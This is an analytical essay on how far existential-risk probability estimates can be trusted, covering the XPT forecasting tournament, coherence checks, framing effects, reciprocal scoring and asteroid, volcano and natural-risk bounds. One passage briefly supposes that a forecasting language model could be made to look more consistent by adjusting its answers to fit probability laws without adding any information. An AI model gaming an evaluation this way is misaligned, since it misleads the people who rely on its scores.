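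In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies during the discussion, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

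By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute graded them in a report called *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Both groups were most clearly wrong about AI, which improved much faster than they expected. Here are the probabilities they gave to four results that happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

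| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so the mistakes aren't independent. Anyone who misjudged that pace was likely to miss on every row, but the superforecasters missed by more.

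On climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

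Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did less well against simple rules, failing to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This makes the no-change rule a poor model for estimating extinction risk, because it would put the risk at zero and appear correct for as long as humans survived.

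Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes. Both groups' forecasts for AI were too low even after the institute combined them. The median of a hundred extinction estimates should likewise be less erratic than a single estimate, but it could still be ten times too high or too low.

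### What the missing correlation means

The institute also divided the participants into quarters by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate quarter had given much lower estimates than the rest, we'd have had some reason to prefer low estimates.

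The median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. On these 38 questions, the superforecasters' record was no better than the experts', which weakens the argument for preferring the lower estimates because of that record. The result doesn't favour the experts' 6% either.

It also doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, and luck hides correlations. Suppose skill really does have a correlation of 0.3 with lower estimates of risk, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill. The correlation we should expect to see is then

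0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

Among 150 people, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation between about −0.16 and 0.16 95% of the time, so we could easily miss a real link of this size. The participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

Even a strong correlation would have shown only that people who are good at two-year questions tend to hold a certain view about 2100. We'd still have to assume that their skill extends that far. Different tests of skill may also support different estimates. A commenter under the institute's announcement looked at the forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his contests. Samotsvety and two of the others gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample and that he may have noticed it because he agrees with them.

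The AI results give some support to the higher estimates, since people who expected slow progress had a reason to think AI wouldn't be dangerous for a long time. But they don't settle the matter, because speed is only part of the disagreement. The median superforecaster put extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Suppose a superforecaster got to 0.38% by giving an 80% chance that AI capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100, and a 0.475% chance that it would then do so. If the recent progress makes her certain that such AI will exist by then, her estimate rises only to 0.475%. To reach 3%, she would also have to think that AI is more dangerous. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

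More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who forecast accurately over two.

The choice of questions matters as much as the number of them. Correctly forecasting the price of hydrogen shows good judgement, but that price has very little to do with whether humanity survives. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their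 minds the most. That seems a better use of short-range forecasts, because each side says beforehand which results would count against its view.

### Whether the estimates fit together

We can check whether estimates are coherent without waiting to see what happens. De Finetti's betting argument for coherence doesn't work for extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen, but he also gave an argument based on accuracy.

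Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 60% chance of holding and a 60% chance of collapsing. One of these will happen and the other won't, so her Brier penalties will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she had said 50% for each, the total would have been 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. She would have done better with 50% either way, so we can tell that she made a mistake without waiting to see what happens to the treaty. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of estimates, there is a coherent set that would get a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

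But the improvement here is only 0.02. Someone who gave the treaty a 99% chance of holding and a 1% chance of collapsing would be coherent, but if it collapsed, her penalties would total 1.96.

The separate hazards in Ord's table add up to 19%, slightly more than his total of 16.7%. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the entries mean. If each entry is the probability that this hazard will be the one that destroys humanity's potential, only one can come true, and the total should be exactly 19%. If each entry is the probability that a hazard would be enough on its own, two could come true in the same century, and the total could be anywhere from 10%, his largest entry, to 19%. It would be close to 10% if the hazards nearly always came together, and about 18% if they were independent. Ord's 16.7% is coherent on the second reading. Because it is below the figure for independent hazards,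 it suggests that a world that handles one danger badly is a bit more likely to handle the others badly too.

So Ord's table passes the check, or fails it by two percentage points. Either result is almost no evidence about whether one in six is the right sort of number, because the table would pass or fail in the same way if we divided every figure in it, including the total, by a hundred.

Adding up probabilities is a less reliable check on a group's estimates, because medians don't have to add up even when each person's estimates do. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.46%, less than half their 1% median for extinction from all causes. Other hazards could account for some of the difference, but it may also come from using medians. For example, suppose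 three forecasters each give extinction a 1% chance, but one worries only about AI, another only about nuclear war, and the third only about pathogens. Each forecaster is coherent, yet the group's median is zero for every hazard and 1% for the total. We therefore have to check coherence person by person.

Another check is to compare estimates for different dates, because extinction by 2100 can't be less probable than extinction by 2050. We can't apply this check to Ord's estimate, because he gave only one horizon. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put extinction by AI at about one in a million by the end of 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. These figures pass, but the test is easy. If we spread the 0.38% evenly over the years from 2022, the risk by 2030 would be about 390 in a million, far above the forecast of one in a million. That gap should worry a forecaster who believed the risk was constant,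 but one who expected the danger to grow rapidly could accept both forecasts.

People do fail such tests. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of someone who thinks a war within the next three years is less likely than a war in just one of those years. Another person might think a war somewhere in the world is less likely than a war in one particular region. Karger and his colleagues think these checks are most valuable for extreme events with probabilities near zero, where feedback on accuracy is hard to get and even careful people can be erratic.

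An estimate can be coherent and still be impossible to revise in response to evidence. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 5 of 157 forecasters gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for extinction by AI. Zero is coherent as long as the forecaster also gives zero to every way extinction could happen. But under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Presumably most of these forecasters meant that the probability was too small to bother with, not that it was exactly zero.

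Researchers have also started to grade language models on consistency, by asking a model sets of logically related questions about the distant future and comparing its answers straight away. In one project, a fairly small model trained on forecasting questions became competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025. Its long-range predictions also became much more consistent.

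Consistency and accuracy improved together in that case, which is encouraging. A forecaster who pays attention to the evidence should make fewer careless mistakes of both kinds. But this is only one model, and the training may have improved the two separately. Someone could also make a model more consistent by adjusting its answers until they obeyed the laws of probability, without adding any information about the world. If people chose forecasters for their consistency, this adjustment would be the easiest way to look good.

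### Odds and percentages

The most striking failure of coherence comes from a survey that the XPT's researchers gave to 912 American college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median answer of 5% for extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten known probabilities. These included a coin toss, the one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the one in ten million chance that a newborn baby will become US president.

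| Question to the public | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

A 5% chance is one in 20, so the first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000. The second pair differs by a factor of 600,000. Both kinds of question are about the same quantity, so no single belief about extinction fits both answers in a pair.

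We can't tell from this which answer is closer to what people believe. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% without meaning to claim it's 100,000 times as likely as a particular newborn becoming president. In the other version, the examples may have drawn people towards answers in the millions. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we don't know how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, one commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed using the odds format with examples of common events, such as a die landing on five.

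Many respondents may have had no degree of belief about extinction before someone asked. They may have just felt that it was unlikely, and chosen an answer that seemed to mean "unlikely" in the survey's response format. If so, the 5% shouldn't be reported as what the public thinks the risk is.

The survey doesn't show how much the format affects experts and superforecasters. A member of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. He thought it probably mattered less for the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That's plausible, but as another commenter replied, the effect is so large that it could be much smaller for these groups and still matter. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of 750,000,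 their 1% could have been one in 100,000.

A simple experiment could test whether experts give different estimates when asked for percentages than when asked for odds. Half of a group would be asked for each, and both halves would see the same examples or none. Until someone does this, we have more reason to trust a number from a person who has worked it out in both forms, as Ord did when he wrote "1 in 6" next to entries as small as one in a billion.

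### Predicting what other forecasters will predict

A forecaster who makes an estimate for 2100 gets no feedback and no reward for being right, so it's hard to know how much effort she has put in. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest a target that she can be graded on within days. The organisers choose people with excellent records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person forecasts the long-run question, and her prize is larger the smaller the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median.

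The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936. Newspaper readers win a prize for picking the faces that most other readers will pick, so they try to guess what everybody else will guess instead of judging which faces are prettiest. The hope is that reciprocal scoring avoids this because everyone expects the others to be trying to find the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, which is the option people choose when they want to agree and can't communicate. Two friends who get separated in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. For forecasters who expect one another to be careful, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

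Karger and colleagues use a small example to show what this requires. Three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they could say zero, after a quick search they could say 100 million, and after serious modelling they could say 500 million. They get a large prize if all three give the same number and nothing otherwise. If all three say zero, they all win, and none can gain by changing her answer. The same is true for 100 million and 500 million. So the prize alone doesn't give them a reason to do the modelling.

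To get rid of the lazy solutions, the argument needs some assumptions:

1. At least one of the three always does the serious work, and the other two know it.
2. The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
3. Everybody believes that people who do the serious work will arrive at the same number.

The lazy answers then lose, because the hard-working forecaster will say 500 million and the others can only win by matching her.

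The first two assumptions seem reasonable if the organisers choose people carefully and pay them well. The third is the problem for questions about extinction. People in the XPT worked on the questions for months and still reached medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI. Anyone who knows this has no reason to expect that hard work will lead everyone to the same estimate.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average,

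*f* = (*a* × *t* + *b* × *m*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *t* is her own estimate, *m* is the average she expects from the others, *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* is how much the prize rewards agreement. If she thinks the others have evidence as good as hers and no bias, she'll expect their average to equal her own estimate, and she'll simply report it.

Suppose instead that her estimate for extinction is 10%, that she expects the others to say 1%, and that the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth. Her best forecast is (10% + 3 × 1%) / 4, or 3.25%. A larger prize would make her work harder but would also bring her forecast closer to 1%. The organisers would see the two sides agreeing and might think the evidence had persuaded her.

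Private information creates a similar temptation. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know, she does best to ignore it when she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the probability that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Their other safeguards are to keep team members anonymous so that friends can't collude, and to require everyone to contribute to the discussion so that nobody can leave the work to others.

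### How well it worked on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for the last day of that month, such as new Covid cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They were randomly divided into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third was a control group, whose winners were chosen at random.

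| Group | People | Median error, compared with the control group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Lower numbers are better, and the units are standard deviations. (The control group's median is below its average because a few people made very large errors.) Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than no incentive. When Karger and colleagues graded the whole range of outcomes each person had given, not only the middle estimate, the superforecaster-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 compared with −0.61.

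This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, at least on questions like these. But the panel they were trying to match was more accurate than everyone else, and participants had a link to past data for each question. If the panel had believed something false about the Indian epidemic, participants would have had a reason to copy the mistake. For extinction, we don't know whether the panel is accurate, which is what we were hoping to find out.

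Their second study, begun in the summer of 2020, was closer to how such estimates would really be used. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how far each of 13 policies would reduce the number if the government introduced it immediately. Nobody can check most of these answers, since the government didn't do what the questions described. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

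They could check the forecasts without any new policy. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 by the end of September 2021. The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, but the 2021 figure was almost three times their median with three months still to go. A team can be wrong about the total and still be right about which policy would save the most lives. Some later research supported the ranking, for example by finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order above every other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

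Afterwards, Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That distortion is small, but these forecasters mostly agreed with one another, and someone whose estimate is ten times the median has much more to gain by hiding it.

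### Agreement without truth

Even if everyone is honest, the two teams may share a bias. They might have read the same books, or learned their habits on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually right. Each team would then win a prize for predicting the other's mistake. Keeping the teams apart doesn't remove a bias they had before the tournament started.

Published estimates make this worse. Once everybody has seen that superforecasters said 1%, a forecaster can, without analysing the question further, predict that the other team will say something close to 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn in a footnote that the logic of reciprocal scoring breaks down unless organisers block lazy shortcuts, and that it's critical for each team not to know the other's starting beliefs. Yet they also plan to give forecasters Ord's estimates as a benchmark, and the XPT gave its participants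 earlier expert estimates where there were any. Forecasters should know what others have already worked out, but sharing these estimates also gives both teams the same numbers, which they can converge on.

Economists have devised other methods for rewarding honest answers to questions that nobody can check. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. They score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts that 5% of people will put extinction above 10%, but 20% do. Those people get a bonus even though most of the group disagrees with them. This removes some of the pressure to follow the majority, but a whole group can still honestly believe something false. Reciprocal scoring is closer to what economists call output agreement, where two people earn more the closer their answers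 are. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that this game brings out common knowledge, which may be especially scarce on the subject of extinction.

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting the views of others gave lower probabilities to extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This counts in favour of the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' views also tend to be good at predicting events.

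A less interesting explanation is that people with low estimates looked like better judges of the group just because most of the group had low estimates. For example, five forecasters might put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 8% and 20%, each assuming that everyone else thinks the same. The median is 1%, so the two forecasters below it miss by less than one percentage point, while the two above it miss by 7 and 19 points. People very worried about AI did overestimate other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation well, though it would also fit if they were worse judges in general.

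Karger and colleagues say that convergence between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure, second best to comparing forecasts with outcomes, and would give it credibility only where it proves statistically useful. It might do so by making estimates less erratic, reducing systematic bias, or predicting things that people can later observe.

Karger and colleagues test this by asking each long-range question in two ways. Forecasters predict what will happen by, for example, 2030, and they also predict the other team's median answer. The organisers can grade the second prediction at once and the first when the date arrives. With many pairs, they can check whether the people who best predicted the other team also predicted events accurately, and how quickly that connection weakens as the questions look further ahead. Karger and colleagues expect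 both kinds of forecast to become less accurate with time, but the ones that get quick feedback to do so more slowly. They acknowledged in 2022 that this was a guess.

We can check whether the method makes extinction estimates less erratic, since that only requires comparing the estimates with one another. We can also check whether it improves forecasts of wars, epidemics and AI capabilities over ten or even thirty years. But to check whether it reduces bias in the extinction estimates, we'd need to know the real risk. If reciprocal scoring moved a group's median from 6% to 1%, for example, we couldn't otherwise tell whether it had removed a bias or added one.

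## How much evidence stands behind the numbers

We can find out where each estimate of extinction risk came from, even though we can't check it against the true risk. Ord lists asteroids and AI in the same table, which can make both figures look measured, but some of his estimates are much less objective than others. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers shouldn't take the numbers to be "completely objective".

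| Hazard | What people have counted | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Craters on the Moon, orbits of nearby asteroids | How big an impact would have to be to end humanity |
| Supervolcanoes | Dated eruptions | Whether people would survive the cold and hunger afterwards |
| All natural hazards together | About 200,000 years of human survival | Whether that record applies to the modern world |
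| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory infections, small attacks | How likely a small incident is to become a global one |
| AI | No comparable events | Nearly everything |

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Asteroids are the hazard with the most data, yet the two figures that Stern compared, one in 300 million per century and Ord's one in a million, differ by a factor of 300. The lower figure comes from Salotti's *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022), which considers only objects about 100 kilometres across. An impact of that size would kill everything on the Earth's surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Salotti thinks a ten-kilometre asteroid, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would leave some safe places to live.

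Nobody has observed a 100-kilometre asteroid impact, so Salotti extrapolated from the number and size of craters on the Moon. Depending on the method, he got a probability of such an impact between 0.03 and 0.37 for the next billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the low end comes to 3 in a billion per century, or about one in 330 million, which is the figure Stern rounded. The high end is about one in 27 million.

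Most of the difference from Ord comes from the size of the asteroid. According to a formula that Salotti takes from earlier surveys, the number of asteroids near the Earth that are more than *D* kilometres across is about

1148 × *D*^(−2.354).

That gives five asteroids over ten kilometres (astronomers know of four), and it makes asteroids over 100 kilometres about 226 times rarer. Ord's long-run figure for a ten-kilometre impact is one in 1.5 million per century. Dividing that by 226 gives one in 340 million, almost exactly the low end of Salotti's range. So the two men disagree about how large an asteroid it would take to cause extinction, but hardly at all about how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which needs a smaller impact than extinction does.

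The asteroid orbits that astronomers have plotted are also evidence about the coming century. Readly's *A new study suggests we’re safe from big impacts* (2023) reports that a team led by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz at the University of Colorado Boulder found that none of the nearly 1,000 known near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across is likely to hit us in the next thousand years. Earlier calculations reached only a century ahead.

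There is no 100-kilometre asteroid near the Earth now, and one would usually take millions of years to drift here. Salotti therefore thinks the main danger in the next 100 years is a giant comet from the outer solar system, which we might see coming only six years ahead. He estimates that 1.5 such comets have orbits that cross ours, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each visit carries a 2.4 in a billion chance of a collision. The risk over 100 years is then

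1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 450 billion. He warns that his results could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

That is 450,000 times lower than Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, the hazard that scientists understand best. The difference depends mainly on how many people would survive an impact that nobody has experienced, so studying more craters wouldn't settle it. Physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much dust would ruin farming worldwide, but they can't calculate whether a few thousand people somewhere would still find enough food.

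Ord puts the risk of a civilisation-threatening supervolcano at 100 times that of asteroids and comets combined, according to Wiblin and colleagues, but researchers disagree about how often very large eruptions happen. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists two published estimates for eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years. The worst eruption of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out our ancestors, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

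### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

We can avoid listing natural hazards one by one, and the danger of leaving one out, by turning Ord's argument from humanity's long survival into a numerical limit. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes has always been the same, and call it *μ*. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−*μt*). If some value of *μ* would have given our species less than a 5% chance of lasting this long, we can reject it at the usual 95% level of confidence. The limit is where

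e^(−*μt*) = 0.05, so *μ* = ln 20 / *t* ≈ 3 / *t*.

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the limit is 3/200,000 a year, which is about one in 67,000, or 0.15% per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the same reasoning at two other confidence levels, and to the two million years since our genus, *Homo*, appeared.

| Chance of surviving this long at the limit | Yearly limit from 200,000 years | Yearly limit from 2 million years |
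|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 670,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and our history could look the same even if the real risk were a thousand times lower. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives Ord's figure for all natural risks as one in 10,000 per century. This is 15 times below the 95% limit for our species, but close to the limit for the whole genus, about one in 6,700 per century.

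A single best guess for the chance of an event that has never happened requires some convention. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a formula from engineering, 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years without a failure. For 200,000 years without human extinction, it gives about one in 600,000 a year, one-ninth of the 95% upper limit for the same period.

### Only survivors can count

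One objection is that our long survival might not be evidence that the risk of natural extinction is low. If a natural disaster had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to study the record. Any species that learns to date its own fossils will find that it has never gone extinct, however dangerous its planet is.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a species always needs exactly 195,000 years to develop science. Any species that can do the calculation must then have survived that long, so only the last 5,000 of our 200,000 years count as evidence. The 95% limit rises from 3/200,000 a year to 3/5,000 a year, or from 0.15% to about 6% per century.

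Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the objection only has this force if science arrives at an almost fixed time. Suppose instead that science can arrive at any time, by chance, and takes a million years on average. If natural disasters wiped out a typical species within 1,000 years, the rare species that reached science would have got there unusually fast, after about 1,000 years. Our history is much longer than that, so it is still evidence that the risk is low. In this model, even if science is extremely slow to arrive on average, the 95% limit only rises from one in 67,000 a year to about one in 42,000.

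They also think a fixed timetable is implausible. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, a species would have only about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who explains our existence by that much luck should also allow that a species might instead get lucky by developing science early. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while the equivalent change in Europe came about 45,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable can't have been very strict.

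The best reply, I'd argue on their behalf, is the evidence from other species, since our existence didn't depend on most of them surviving. 

Based on fossils, the extinction rate for a mammal species is at most about 1.8 per million years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. A generous count gives 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. The extinction rates implied by these figures are all below the upper limits for our species at every confidence level in the table that starts from 200,000 years.

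### Hazards without a long record

The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Baum argues that this excludes more dangers than it seems to, because the harm from a natural disaster depends on the society it hits. A Stone Age band had no power grid for a solar storm to damage and no world food trade for a volcanic winter to disrupt. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so the 95% limit on the chance of its permanent collapse is 3/10,000 a year, or about 3% per century. The record of modern global civilisation is too short to rule out much.

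New technologies have an even shorter record. When Baum puts the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to 2022 into his formula, he gets about 0.4% a year, which would be 35% per century. The calculation uses only the age of nuclear weapons, so any invention from 1945 that could conceivably destroy the world would get the same number.

To say more, people have to add assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start with President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. They point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But both Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are judgements.

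There is a little more data on engineered pandemics. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They describe two ways to use the data. One is to fit a curve to the death tolls of past biological attacks and extend it to attacks far larger than any on record. The other is to multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches a modified flu virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. Two teams used the second method to estimate the risk from the same research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

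Experts' opinions can also depend on how they are asked. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. The specialists doubted it. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, now because he or she trusted public health services to stop it in time.

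Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group. Beard, Rowe and Fox rated individual opinions "very low" for handling uncertainty. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish such estimates mention having been trained. They also found that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. Their review came out in 2020, so it doesn't include the XPT, which collected opinions much more carefully.

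### The chance that the argument is wrong

When two calculations differ by seven orders of magnitude, at least one has gone badly wrong, and its authors presumably didn't know. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small probabilities. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report can only tell us P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability we want is

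P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and we think there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. The report's own figure has almost no effect on the answer. It could have said one in a trillion and we'd still end up at one in a million.

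The result depends just as much on P(*X*|not *A*), which is harder to judge. Here is the same report, still with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If we had no reason to fear it in the first place, our case belongs near the bottom of the table.

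Most scientific work probably has more than a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

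The work on natural risks also contains small errors. Salotti's summary table gives the low end of his crater range as 3 in 100 million per century, but 0.03 per billion years is 3 in a billion per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that a species with a yearly risk of one in 10,000 has a one in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but the chance is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. The authors and reviewers missed both errors, though neither changes a conclusion.

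A more serious case arose before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State. Physicists calculated that its chance of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a gap in the reasoning. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk.

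Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. A later study gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would be harmless, all of which would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have been making similar charged black holes for billions of years without harm. Third, if both of those arguments failed, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

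The formula applies to asteroids too. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Salotti is wrong about how large an asteroid would have to be to cause human extinction, and that if he is, the risk is Ord's one in a million. This adds one in a billion to the overall risk, about 450 times Salotti's result. So even the estimate with the most data behind it depends mostly on judgement, because the risk calculated from the data is so small.

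For large estimates, the possibility of error can instead lower the overall figure. If someone argues that the risk from AI is 10%, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is worthless and the risk is 0.1%, the overall figure is about 5%. The formula moves extreme estimates towards whatever we would have believed without the argument, so it doesn't support raising every estimate of extinction risk. For AI, people disagree about what we should believe without the argument.

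### The case against using AI estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes the estimates useless to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction by AI.

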